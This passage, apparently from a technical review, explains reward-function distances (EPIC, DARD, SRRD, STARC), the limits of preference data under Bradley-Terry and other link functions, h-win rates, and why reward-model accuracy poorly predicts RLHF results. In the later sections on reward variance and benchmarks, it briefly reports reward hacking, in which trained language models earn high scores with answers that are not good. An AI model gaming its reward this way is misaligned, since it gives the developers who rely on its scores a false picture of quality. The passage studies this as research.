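The Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) averages over next states that follow from the observed transitions. These averages don't fully cancel Φ, so the formula adds four more to remove the remainder. Some of the added averages still require transitions that may be missing, but the formula is designed so that the data usually contain at least some of them. If M is the largest absolute value of Φ and Z is the largest unshaped reward, the leftover shaping, relative to the size of the canonical reward, is at most M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. The proof of these upper bounds assumes that nearly all transitions that follow the environment's dynamics are in the data.

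The experiments support the claim more directly. On 20-by-20 versions of a grid and of the bouncing-balls game, the researchers drew samples from a reward and a shaped copy of it, which should be at distance 0 from each other. The shaping was one to five times as large as the reward. Over 200 trials per setting, SRRD approached 0 with much less data than the others. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, coverage stayed below 10% and EPIC did little better than a plain correlation with no canonicalization.

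They also used the distances to identify agents. They computed several reward functions from each agent's trajectories, then assigned each new reward function to the agent with the most similar rewards. The table gives the accuracy for three of the 28 combinations of domain and reward type.

| Task and type of reward | No canonicalization | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, hand-written | 69.8% | 69.3% | 70.0% | 75.8% |
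| Drone combat, inferred from preferences among trajectories | 52.5% | 63.7% | 65.1% | 78.3% |
| Hospital records, hand-written | 53.5% | 56.5% | 57.3% | 59.2% |

SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations and than DARD in 24. Its lead was clearest for hand-written rewards to which the researchers had added shaping, the distortion SRRD removes. The lead was usually smaller for rewards inferred from behaviour, which may differ in other ways.

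The comparison did not include STARC. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that STARC needs the value of each state under some policy, and that computing those values can take about as much computation as the training that reward distances are meant to avoid. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues say their STARC distances take little computation, because any fixed policy will do, even a random one. Both can be right, because the values are easy to compute exactly in a small environment but need a trained neural network in a large one. It is unknown which method does better on sparse data.

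### Why the environment never drops out

A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, where each transition's weight is the expected discounted number of times the policy makes it. The dynamics determine which sets of weights an agent can achieve, and therefore which differences between two reward functions can matter. The reward functions themselves don't specify the dynamics, so any measure of the distance between them needs another source for that information.

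EPIC's distance depends on the distribution the evaluator chooses. In the two-state world, suppose the evaluator keeps the same canonical rewards but correlates them only over steps that begin at home. The rewards for those steps are −0.5 and 0.5 under Arrive, and −0.125 and 0.125 under Stay. They are perfectly correlated, so the distance falls from 0.29 to 0, although neither reward function has changed. DARD also depends on such a distribution, as well as on a transition model. SRRD depends on what the sampled agent happened to do.

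STARC needs the true dynamics, or at least the ability to sample from them. Its creators don't regard this as a serious limitation, since an evaluator can use the environment where the agent will work. But problems arise when that environment differs from the one that produced the data. In the earlier example, an action leads to X or Y with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 in either case, and another gives 1,001 for X and −999 for Y. Both have an expected value of 1, so they are equivalent. If the chance of X rises to 51%, the expected value of the second becomes 21, and if it falls to 49%, it becomes −19. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved more generally that if a learning method can't detect this kind of redistribution of reward between outcomes, the expected rewards it has learned could take any value wherever the new dynamics differ from the old ones.

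The discount factor causes the same problem, because shaping cancels only for the γ in its formula. Arrive and Shaped are equivalent at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0.9, the best plan under Arrive is still to go to the goal and stay there, which has a return of 10, compared with 0 for staying at home. Under Shaped, the same plan gives a reward of 3 once and then −1 at every later step, for a return of −6, and the best plan is never to leave home. Nyanhongo and colleagues didn't know the right γ for their inferred rewards either, and chose it by trying several values and keeping the one that classified best.

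Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that a nearly correct discount factor or model of the dynamics doesn't guarantee a nearly correct order of policies, as they had presumed in 2022 that it would. If a method that infers rewards from behaviour can't detect shaping, even an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor γ can leave the learned reward at a STARC distance of 0.5 from the true one, where the maximum is 1. The same holds for small errors in the dynamics if the method can't detect redistribution, and the standard models of human behaviour in this field can detect neither. These are worst cases, and the proofs rely on rewards as contrived as the one with values of 1,001 and −999. Knowing that the true reward has a simpler form could rule them out, but the evaluator would need to know this before measuring any distance to it. For example, if the true reward function rewards only a single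 transition, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best.

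## What can comparison data say about how much one answer is better?

Reward distances such as EPIC and STARC compare two known reward functions. A chatbot's developers rarely have the reward function they intend, so they infer scores from a record of which answers people picked. Which of two models ranks higher depends partly on how fully those choices determine the scores.

Suppose two chatbots, A and B, answer five equally common prompts. On one prompt, people pick A's answer 99% of the time. On each of the other four, they pick B's answer 75% of the time. Which chatbot is better overall depends on how A's one large advantage compares with B's four smaller ones.

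### A separate zero for every prompt

Adding a constant to every score leaves Bradley-Terry predictions unchanged. Annotators normally compare answers to the same prompt, so the constant can differ between prompts, and each prompt has its own arbitrary zero. If an answer about taxes scores 3 and a poem scores 1, we can't tell from the scores which is better. Similarly, a rule such as "reject any answer below 2" has no fixed meaning across prompts.

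This freedom doesn't affect the comparison when two models answer the same prompts, because each constant shifts both averages by the same amount. Whitfill and Slocum consider a developer whose preferences among models meet the four von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions. They prove that two score functions then rank all models the same way if and only if one equals a times the other plus b(x), where a is a positive number shared by all prompts and b(x) can differ from prompt to prompt. Scores on all prompts must therefore use the same unit, though their zero points can differ. For example, doubling the gaps on A's good prompt but not on the other four could change which chatbot has the higher average.

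Annotators could link the zero points of different prompts by comparing answers across them. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, see no theoretical reason to forbid this. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how quality varies, mixing prompts makes annotators' choices more accurate on average, because the gaps in quality between answers tend to be wider. In their illustration, annotators choose correctly about 67% of the time, and about 84% when the variance in quality is ten times larger. But annotators would have to answer odder questions, such as whether a good poem is better than a correct tax answer.

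### Where the unit comes from

The unit of the scores comes from an assumption about how people make mistakes. A link function converts a score gap into a choice probability, and Bradley-Terry uses the logistic one. Sun and colleagues derive it by assuming that each annotator judges an answer by its true score plus a personal error, and that the difference between two such errors follows a logistic distribution. Assuming a normal distribution instead gives a model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927. The two link functions have similar curves, but they imply different score gaps for the same choice probability.

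| Share who pick the better answer | Gap, logistic link | Gap, normal link |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.33 |
| Ratio of the two gaps | 4.18 | 3.45 |

The two links use different units, which is harmless, but they also give different ratios between the advantages, which no change of unit can reconcile. As a result, the same votes can favor either answer. With the logistic link, A's one advantage is worth 4.60 and B's four are worth 4.39 together, so A is better. With the normal link, A's advantage is worth 2.33 and B's four are worth 2.70 together, so B is better.

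More data can sometimes show which link is right, because the links can predict different results for a third comparison. Suppose people prefer X to Y 90% of the time and Y to Z 90% of the time. X should then beat Z in 98.8% of comparisons under the logistic link and 99.5% under the normal one, so an evaluator would have to tell whether Z wins 1.2% or 0.5% of the time. With milder preferences of 60% and 70%, the predictions are 77.8% and 78.2%, which are nearly impossible to tell apart in practice.

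*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) shows that comparisons can, in principle, determine the score gaps between answers up to a common unit, without assuming a particular curve that links gaps to choice probabilities. Kallus assumes that these probabilities depend on the gap through one increasing function, which is unknown but the same for all prompts. Gaps must add up, so the gap from X to Z is the gap from X to Y plus the gap from Y to Z. Stretching the gaps unevenly breaks this sum, and only multiplying them all by a constant preserves it. The result requires prompts with at least three answers, compared across a rich enough range of gaps. Most preference datasets are much thinner, with a single comparison per prompt.

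Assuming the wrong link also worsens training results. Kallus simulated training on 1,000 comparisons and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. A standard method that assumes a logistic link did well when the true link was logistic, and did worse the further the true link was from logistic. A method that estimated the link from the data did best throughout.

The assumption of a common link may fail. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) studies votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from anonymous chatbots. It reports that Luce's axiom, the choice principle behind Bradley-Terry, fails for these votes, and that the published odds between related versions of a model can be wrong as a result.

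Whitfill and Slocum raise a more basic difficulty: a lopsided vote shows that people can easily tell which answer is better, but it's weak evidence that the difference matters much. Nearly everyone picks a correctly spelled answer over an otherwise identical one with an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone picks accurate health information over dangerously wrong advice. If the votes are the same for both pairs, the formula assigns them the same gap. Even the gaps that Kallus's theorem recovers are the ones that determine which answer people choose, and a developer may care about something else.

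Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, regard the noise assumptions behind Bradley-Terry as mostly unverifiable, and they give a case where even the right noise model isn't enough. Suppose the probability of choosing a over b is v(a) / (v(a) + v(b)), and utility is v rather than its logarithm r. Multiplying every utility on one prompt by ten then leaves the choice probabilities unchanged but makes that prompt count ten times as much in the total. If utility were r, the same change would only add a constant to every answer's utility on that prompt, which is harmless.

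### When order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need to get the gaps between scores right. Reward models are often used to pick the highest-scoring of several answers to a prompt, and that choice stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the scores. They therefore propose order consistency as the goal, meaning that the learned scores put every two prompt-answer pairs in the same order as the true scores. Two ways to pursue it are Bradley-Terry training and an ordinary classifier that predicts, for each answer separately, whether it won its comparison.

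This position is right for choosing among answers to one prompt, whatever one thinks about utility. But their definition also covers pairs of answers to different prompts, and same-prompt comparisons do not determine how those answers are ordered.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) goes further and questions whether any meaningful numerical reward exists beyond the order of the answers, if we can only observe it through comparisons. It proposes measuring a reward model by how often it picks the wrong answer in a pair. Kallus's theorem is a reason for caution here, because noisy choices can reveal more than the order if they all share the same link function.

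Getting the order of answers right also offers some protection in training. Developers usually train a model to earn high scores while penalizing it for drifting from a reference model, its starting point. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the learned reward preserves the true order, the best model under this objective has a higher average true reward than the reference model. This is because training moves probability towards higher-scoring answers, which are also the better ones. The improvement may still fall well short of the best result that the same amount of drift would allow.

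Learning only the order of answers, and not the size of the gaps between them, can even improve accuracy when labels are unreliable. Nishimori and colleagues trained reward models to predict which of two handwritten digits was larger, using either a standard logistic loss or a sigmoid loss that recovers only the order. With clean labels, the sigmoid version ranked 91.2% of test pairs correctly and the logistic version 89.8%. After the researchers flipped 40% of the training labels, the sigmoid version ranked 68.8% correctly and the logistic version 58.3%.

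Their theorem, however, does not account for prompts. If a model could improve its answer to each prompt independently, the guarantee would hold for every prompt. But real models use the same parameters for all prompts, so improving the answer to one can worsen the answer to another. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples while training a model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the model directly on preferred and rejected answers. The overall loss fell, but on 27% of the examples it ended higher than it began. Once some answers get worse, a developer can't determine whether the model has improved overall just from knowing how answers rank on each prompt.

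### Win rates and the choice of h

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, ask what we can conclude about a whole model from preference data alone. Their evaluation rule scores the model based on how often each prompt occurs, how likely people are to prefer one answer to another, and which opponent supplies the comparison answers. They impose two conditions on this rule.

- **Preference-consistency:** Suppose there is only one prompt, and the model and its opponent each have only one possible answer. The number must then be h(p), where p is the probability that people prefer the model's answer and h is some strictly increasing function.
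- **Prevalence-consistency:** If a model behaves like model 1 with probability 0.7 and like model 2 with probability 0.3, its number must be 0.7 times the first model's plus 0.3 times the second's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and mixtures of opponents.

Only one kind of evaluation meets these conditions. Every model is a mixture of single answers, and prompts and opponents are mixtures in the same way. Preference-consistency makes the value of each single case h(p), and prevalence-consistency requires averaging these values, weighted by how often each case occurs. Zhang and Ranganath call this average the h-win rate. It is the ordinary win rate when h(p) = p.

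Average reward belongs to the same family, with h as the logit, log(p / (1 − p)). Under Bradley-Terry, the logit of p equals the score of the model's answer minus the score of the opponent's. Averaging gives the model's mean score minus the opponent's mean score, and the opponent's mean is the same for every model under test. Three choices of h give the following results for chatbot A with B as its opponent.

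| h | Average for A | Value if evenly matched | Better chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, the ordinary win rate | 0.398 | 0.5 | B |
| Gap under the normal link | −0.074 | 0 | B |
| Logit, or average reward under Bradley-Terry | 0.040 | 0 | A |

All three satisfy both conditions, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one. The choice of opponent is also open, and it can change which model ranks higher. Suppose Bradley-Terry holds, a steady model always scores 0, and an erratic one scores 3 or −3 with equal probability. Against a weak opponent that always scores −4, the steady model wins 98.2% of comparisons and the erratic one 86.5%. Against a strong opponent that always scores 4, the steady model wins 1.8% and the erratic one 13.5%. The logit version ties the two models in both cases because their mean scores are equal.

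Zhang and Ranganath prove that these disagreements vanish at the optimum if Bradley-Terry holds. A model that always gives the highest-scoring answer maximizes the h-win rate for every h and every opponent. In the five-prompt case, that model would give A's answer to the first prompt and B's to the rest. Neither A nor B is that model, so the result doesn't help someone who has to choose between them.

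They also trained models towards three versions of h on two datasets. No version was consistently best, and how well the optimization went mattered more than the choice of h. But they scored every trained model by its ordinary win rate, so the experiment can't show whether a different h would have been a better measure.

Prevalence-consistency is a stronger assumption than it looks, because it assumes the averaging that expected utility theory derives from its independence condition. The company in Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's example, which considers a chatbot unusable if even a small share of its output is offensive, violates both prevalence-consistency and independence.

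Their other objection is that a system that wins most comparisons may sometimes fail catastrophically, and it applies even if the evaluator accepts averaging. Suppose a system gives slightly clearer answers than its rival on 95 prompts out of 100 and dangerous medical advice on the other five. If 99% of people pick the better answer each time, the system's win rate is 94.1%, and the logit version also puts it far ahead. A function h that penalized lopsided defeats heavily enough would rank the rival higher, but it would penalize a 99-to-1 defeat over a spelling mistake just as heavily. No choice of h avoids this, because its only input is the vote share, which doesn't measure severity.

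### Why more comparisons don't settle trade-offs

Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility proof needs only two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to the first prompt, and model 2 gives the better answer to the second. Two developers agree on both comparisons, but one values the improvement on the first prompt at 3 and on the second at 1, and so wants model 1. The other has the values reversed and wants model 2. Their preference datasets are identical no matter how many comparisons they collect, so any algorithm that uses only those data must return the same model to both, and one of them gets the wrong model.

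The proof assumes that each recorded choice depends only on which answer is better. If the developers chose with Bradley-Terry noise, the one who cared more about the first prompt would make fewer mistakes there, and the two datasets would differ. The dispute therefore depends on whether people's mistakes are a reliable guide to what they value. Whitfill and Slocum give two reasons for doubt: the spelling-mistake case, and the fact that datasets usually contain only one choice per pair, so we can't observe how often people prefer each answer. The second reason is less convincing, because Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network can recover the gaps from sparse comparisons by pooling similar answers, provided the link is right and the true score varies smoothly with the features of the text. Pooling does not, however, solve the problem in the spelling-mistake case.

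Zhao and colleagues study how large the loss can be. They treat training as choosing which of a model's existing strategies to apply to which prompts, when the model can't tell all prompts apart. In the simplest case, the model has to use one strategy for all prompts. The utilities below follow the pattern of their example.

| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
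| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Specialist | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

The careful strategy has the highest total but does not come first on any prompt. The direct strategy beats it on two of the three prompts. Borda count, a voting rule that gives a strategy one point for each rival it beats on each prompt, also ranks the direct strategy first, with 4 points against 3 for the careful strategy and 2 for the specialist. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the standard method of training on human preferences is equivalent to Borda count.

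They prove that no algorithm avoids the problem. Even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, for some utilities the best achievable model beats the trained one by a factor that grows at least with the square root of the number of strategies. This is a worst-case result and doesn't measure how much a typical developer loses.

An experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that the pattern occurs. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they took two correct answers, one of which backtracked to recheck or revise its reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human annotator, preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. Like the careful strategy in the table, backtracking is often unnecessary but can prevent errors on some problems. The experiment didn't measure how much accuracy a model would lose by training on such choices.

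### Asking people how much better

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask labelers how much better one answer is. They collected more than 25,000 judgments from five labelers, who picked the better of two answers and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. In some cases, the labelers measured the difference against a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in money. The extra question added roughly 6–10% to the time per example. The payments were hypothetical, and the labelers agreed about 67% of the time on a small shared set of examples.

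If the stated amounts are true utility gaps and cover every prompt and answer, training on them selects the best available model. The amounts can be true utility gaps only if each dollar is worth the same to a labeler however many they have already spent. The researchers also divided each person's amounts by their standard deviation, which treats different people's typical gaps as equally important. They then compared ordinary DPO with a version that fits the stated amounts.

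| Test | Choices only | With stated amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Selects the model the labeler prefers, all 401 cases | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| The same, in the 48 cases where the methods disagree | 33.3% | 91.7% |
| Favours the preferred answer, held-out pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, substantive differences only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, stylistic differences only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
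| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The first two rows are the most direct evidence. The models in that test differed on only three prompts, so labelers could say which model they preferred overall, and the researchers used that preference as the correct answer. Knowing how much better one answer was clearly helped, but the methods disagreed in only 12% of cases, and choices alone were enough in most of the others.

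The results in the remaining rows, which come from training a full language model, are weaker. Both versions did little better than chance on the held-out pairs and lost nearly every comparison with GPT-4. When pairs were weighted by amount, the advantage ranged from 4 to 28 percentage points across three settings of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. In a simulation where a reward model supplied exact gaps, the version with gaps had a 50% higher average reward, which shows what cardinal data could achieve if people reported it without error.

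Whitfill and Slocum also present the amounts as evidence against Bradley-Terry, because their distribution is more peaked than a logistic curve and has thinner tails. This argument doesn't work as it stands, because Bradley-Terry constrains the noise in judgments of a single pair, while the spread of gaps across many pairs depends on which pairs the researchers chose.

Numerical judgments also need a link to turn them into score gaps. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of generalized Bradley-Terry models for judgments of how much better one answer is. Fitting the stated amounts by squared error, as Whitfill and Slocum do, corresponds to the model in this family with normally distributed judgments. Another model assumes a scale from −1 to 1 and a uniform distribution of judgments when two answers are equally good. Suppose the average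 judgment is 0.5 for one pair and 0.9 for another. The normal model gives score gaps of 0.5 and 0.9, so the second gap is 1.8 times the first, while the uniform model gives gaps of about 1.8 and 10, so the second is about 5.6 times the first.

Coarser labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" need even more interpretation. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats them as ordinal and converts them to numbers that are equally spaced by default, which is a convention. *ResponseRank* (2025) used only the order of such labels, with two levels of strength, and improved a reward model's score on the RewardBench benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Annotators' response times were not a useful signal of strength in the same dataset. RewardBench mainly checks whether a reward model scores the better answer higher,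 so it would miss much of the benefit of more accurate gaps between scores.

### Where the three positions conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the papers address different decisions. Sun and colleagues want to pick a good answer to a prompt, which requires only the order of the answers. Ordering the answers to each prompt isn't enough for Whitfill and Slocum, who want to choose between models that are better on different prompts. Sun and colleagues claim that monotone transformations don't affect optimization, but they limit this claim to settings such as sampling several answers and choosing one. The two positions conflict only if someone extends the claim to choosing between models.

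Zhang and Ranganath's theorem is compatible with the impossibility result, since both concern what preference data can establish without further assumptions. But Zhang and Ranganath want win rate to guide the field, while Whitfill and Slocum want developers to collect a different kind of data. For an evaluator who cares about rare, severe failures, collecting different data is better supported, because no choice of h can separate a fatal error from a trivial one with the same vote share.

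A small amount of this data may be enough. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps the worst-case loss within a constant factor, and the number of cardinal questions it needs grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. They suggest that annotators could flag especially bad answers or say how strong a few of their preferences are. For chatbots A and B, it would be enough to ask whether A's improvement on the first prompt is worth more than B's improvements on the other four combined.

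## Does ranking accuracy show that a reward model is good?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks in the same order as human annotators or another trusted source. A model that scores the better answer 2.1 and the worse one 2.0 counts the same as one that scores them 9 and 0. Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves accuracy unchanged, and the transformation can differ between prompts, since both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. But these transformations can affect training, so two reward models with identical accuracy can produce chatbots that behave differently.

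### What training does with the gaps

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model is the policy, and training adjusts it to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E is the average over prompts x and the answers y that the model π gives. The second term is the penalty for drifting from the reference model π_ref. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the same answers, and β sets the weight of the penalty. As Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, point out, this problem has exactly one solution:

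π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, equally likely before training, with rewards 0 and 1, and β is 1. If p is the probability of the better answer, the objective is p − p ln(2p) − (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p)). Its slope, 1 − ln(p / (1 − p)), is zero at the optimum, where p is 0.73. With rewards of 0 and 2, the optimum moves to 0.88. With rewards of 0 and 0.001, it is 0.50025, so training changes almost nothing, even though the reward model's accuracy is 100% in all three cases.

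Doubling every reward doesn't change the solution if the developer also doubles β, because the solution depends only on the ratio r/β. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt changes only Z(x). But a developer normally sets a single β for all prompts, which can't compensate for a transformation that shrinks the reward gaps on some prompts and not on others. Training therefore requires a unit that all prompts share, as Whitfill and Slocum's theorem does for comparing models.

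Best-of-n selection, which gives the user the highest-scoring of n answers from the language model, has no such requirement. With the same two answers and n = 4, the user gets the better one unless all four draws produce the worse one. The probability of getting the better answer is therefore 15/16, or about 0.94, whether the rewards are 0 and 1 or 0 and 1,000. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n selection, because it picks the same answer as the true reward would.

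### Why bunched scores slow training

The formula for π* describes the end of training, but developers often stop after a few passes through the data, so Razin and colleagues study how quickly the true reward rises. Their central quantity is reward variance, which measures how much the scores vary across the language model's answers to a prompt. It is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, or equivalently half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently drawn answers. If two answers are equally likely and score 0 and 1, the reward variance is 0.25.

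Reward variance depends on the language model as well as the reward model. If the language model's likely answers all get nearly the same score, the variance is small, even when the reward model gives very different scores to answers that the language model almost never gives.

They prove a lower bound on the time training takes to raise the average reward on a prompt by a chosen amount:

time ≥ K / (average reward variance)^(1/3)

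The average runs over the training prompts, and the bound holds for both the true reward and the one used in training. K depends on the chosen rise, β, the maximum answer length and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the bound tenfold. When scores are close together, the gradient, which training uses to adjust the parameters, is close to zero. Its higher derivatives are also small, so the gradient can't grow quickly.

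A lower bound on training time doesn't guarantee that high variance makes training fast, but *MMR1* (2025) gives a lower bound on improvement for REINFORCE, a basic training algorithm. The expected improvement from a prompt is at least proportional to its reward variance.

A second theorem in Razin and colleagues compares two reward models. The first ranks every pair of answers correctly, yet training with it takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward by a given amount. Training with the second is much faster, even though it ranks at most a fraction 2/N of the pairs correctly, where N is the number of possible answers (at most 0.2% for 1,000 answers). The second model gives one very good answer a reward of 1 and all the others rewards near zero, in the wrong order. Training quickly moves probability to the good answer, so the errors among the rest hardly matter. The required time is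 at most proportional to 1 divided by the good answer's initial probability, so fast training is guaranteed only if the language model already produces that answer sometimes.

The proof assumes exact gradients and a simplified language model with a separate adjustable number for each answer. Training with the perfect reward model is slow in the proof because all its rewards lie in an interval of width 1/T, for some large T. Multiplying those rewards and β by T would make training T times as fast and lead to the same final policy, so this version of the theorem depends partly on the units of reward. Rewards can also bunch together in a way that dividing by their full range wouldn't fix, for example when a reward model gives one very unlikely answer a high reward and all the others nearly equal ones.

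### Putting reward models on one scale

Multiplying all rewards by c multiplies their variance by c², so the raw variances of two reward models could differ just because their rewards are on different scales. Razin and colleagues remove this effect before their experiments. For each reward model, they score 10 answers to each of 500 prompts, subtract the mean of the 5,000 scores and divide by their standard deviation.

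The total variance is then 1 for every reward model. Normalized reward variance is roughly the share that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. The rest comes from some prompts having higher average scores than others. Normalized reward variance no longer depends on the unit, but it still depends on each prompt's arbitrary zero. Shifting those zeros by different amounts can raise the overall standard deviation and so lower the normalized variance.

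In the main experiment, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. A reward model called ArmoRM supplied the "true" reward. The researchers trained five other reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying the share of prompts for which the compared answers came from Pythia instead of an existing dataset. They made a sixth by multiplying the true reward by 0.001 on half of the training prompts, which preserves the ranking of answers to each prompt.

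| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on dataset answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% Pythia pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The true reward rose significantly more slowly under the shrunken model than under less accurate ones. Training on one of the imperfect models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself in the first couple of epochs (rounds of training), but the advantage didn't last. With longer training on an imperfect model, the true reward levels off sooner and may fall through reward hacking, in which the language model earns high scores with answers that aren't good. Language models trained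 with accurate reward models also typically drifted less from the starting model in reaching a given true reward.

The shrunken model ranks answers perfectly, but it gives half the prompts a thousandth of the weight of the others. This slows learning and also limits what training can achieve. With the experiments' β of 0.05, and before normalization, a gap shrunk from 1 to 0.001 would raise the probability of the better of two equally likely answers only from 0.5 to 0.505, even after unlimited training. The experiment shows that accuracy misses an important defect, but it doesn't separate the effect of slow learning from that of a wrong trade-off between prompts.

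The next table shows how properties of the six reward models correlate with the rise in true reward after one epoch. Accuracy combines both kinds of answer pairs, and the last column gives the correlation for the average of accuracy and reward variance.

| Experiment | Variance | Accuracy | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.40 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
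| Pythia-1B, different initial training | 0.26 | −0.24 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different true reward | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.73 |

Variance alone predicted the result well only in the first experiment. The combination did better throughout, but six reward models are very few for estimating a correlation, and variance's weight in the average depends on the normalization. The researchers also repeated the second experiment after dividing by the typical spread within prompts, which removes the dependence on each prompt's zero. The original variance measure's correlation with the rise in true reward fell from 0.41 to 0.28, while its correlation with the rise in the training reward stayed at 0.94.

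Scaling up the rewards from a low-variance reward model didn't change the trends in preliminary tests. Razin and colleagues explain that training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers. When the gradient is small, noise can dominate the estimate, and larger rewards amplify the noise along with the gradient.

### No single best reward model

The same reward model can separate one language model's likely answers well and another's badly. Razin and colleagues prove that, as a result, which of two reward models works faster can depend on the language model being trained. They tested this with four public reward models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and language models with 1 to 3 billion. The table shows the rise in true reward for three of the language models and each reward model's score on RewardBench, the accuracy benchmark.

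| Reward model | RewardBench | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | **0.124** |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | **0.176** | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | **0.320** | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

The most accurate reward model on RewardBench was the best teacher for only one of the three language models. High variance alone didn't make a reward model a good teacher either. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all three language models and produced the largest rise in its own scores. But it was the least accurate on their answers, and little of that rise carried over to the true reward.

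Other research also finds that accuracy benchmarks predict training results poorly. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and results after RLHF among the top reward models. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a harder successor, reports six reward models whose benchmark scores ranged from 59.9 to 68.7. The language models trained against them with PPO, a common RLHF algorithm, all scored between 59.5 and 60.4. A reward model could do well on the benchmark and in best-of-n but still do worse in PPO if it was built on a different base model from the language model being trained, or if PPO used prompts unlike those it had been trained on.

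A benchmark tests a reward model on a fixed set of answers, while training searches for the answers that the model scores highest. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out, held-out accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the model stays reliable on the answers that training finds. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise scores by making answers longer, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models performed similarly in best-of-n, but two quickly degraded in PPO because of reward hacking.

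Accuracy also counts every ranking error equally, although some errors help training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) explain why in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. In a simplified model, training pushes a language model towards an answer in proportion to the answer's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose the language model gives a bad answer 89% of the time, a mediocre one 10% and an excellent one 1%, with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The average reward is 0.06, so the push is 0.044 towards the mediocre answer and 0.0094 towards the excellent one. Training can then stall around mediocre answers for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0 removes the push towards it and barely changes the push towards the excellent one, which becomes 0.0099.

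Shang and colleagues designed versions of accuracy that account for the harm of each error. These typically correlated better with performance after RLHF, across several datasets and families of language models, but the correlation could still be weak. Computing them also requires knowing which language model the developer will train, so a single leaderboard based on them can't serve every developer.

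### Replacing scores with quantiles

Another response is to make training itself depend only on order. Balashankar and colleagues replace each reward with a calibrated reward:

C(x, y) = P(r(x, z) < r(x, y)) + ½ × P(r(x, z) = r(x, y))

Here z is a random answer from the reference model to the same prompt. An answer that beats 80% of the reference model's answers gets about 0.8, whatever its original score.

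Applying a strictly increasing function m to the rewards leaves C unchanged. This is because m(r(x, z)) is below m(r(x, y)) exactly when r(x, z) is below r(x, y), and equal rewards stay equal, so both probabilities stay the same. The argument works for each prompt separately, so m can differ between prompts. In the example with two equally likely answers, the calibrated rewards are 0.25 and 0.75 whether the original rewards were 0 and 1 or 0 and 1,000. With β = 1, training gives the better answer a probability of 0.62 in both cases.

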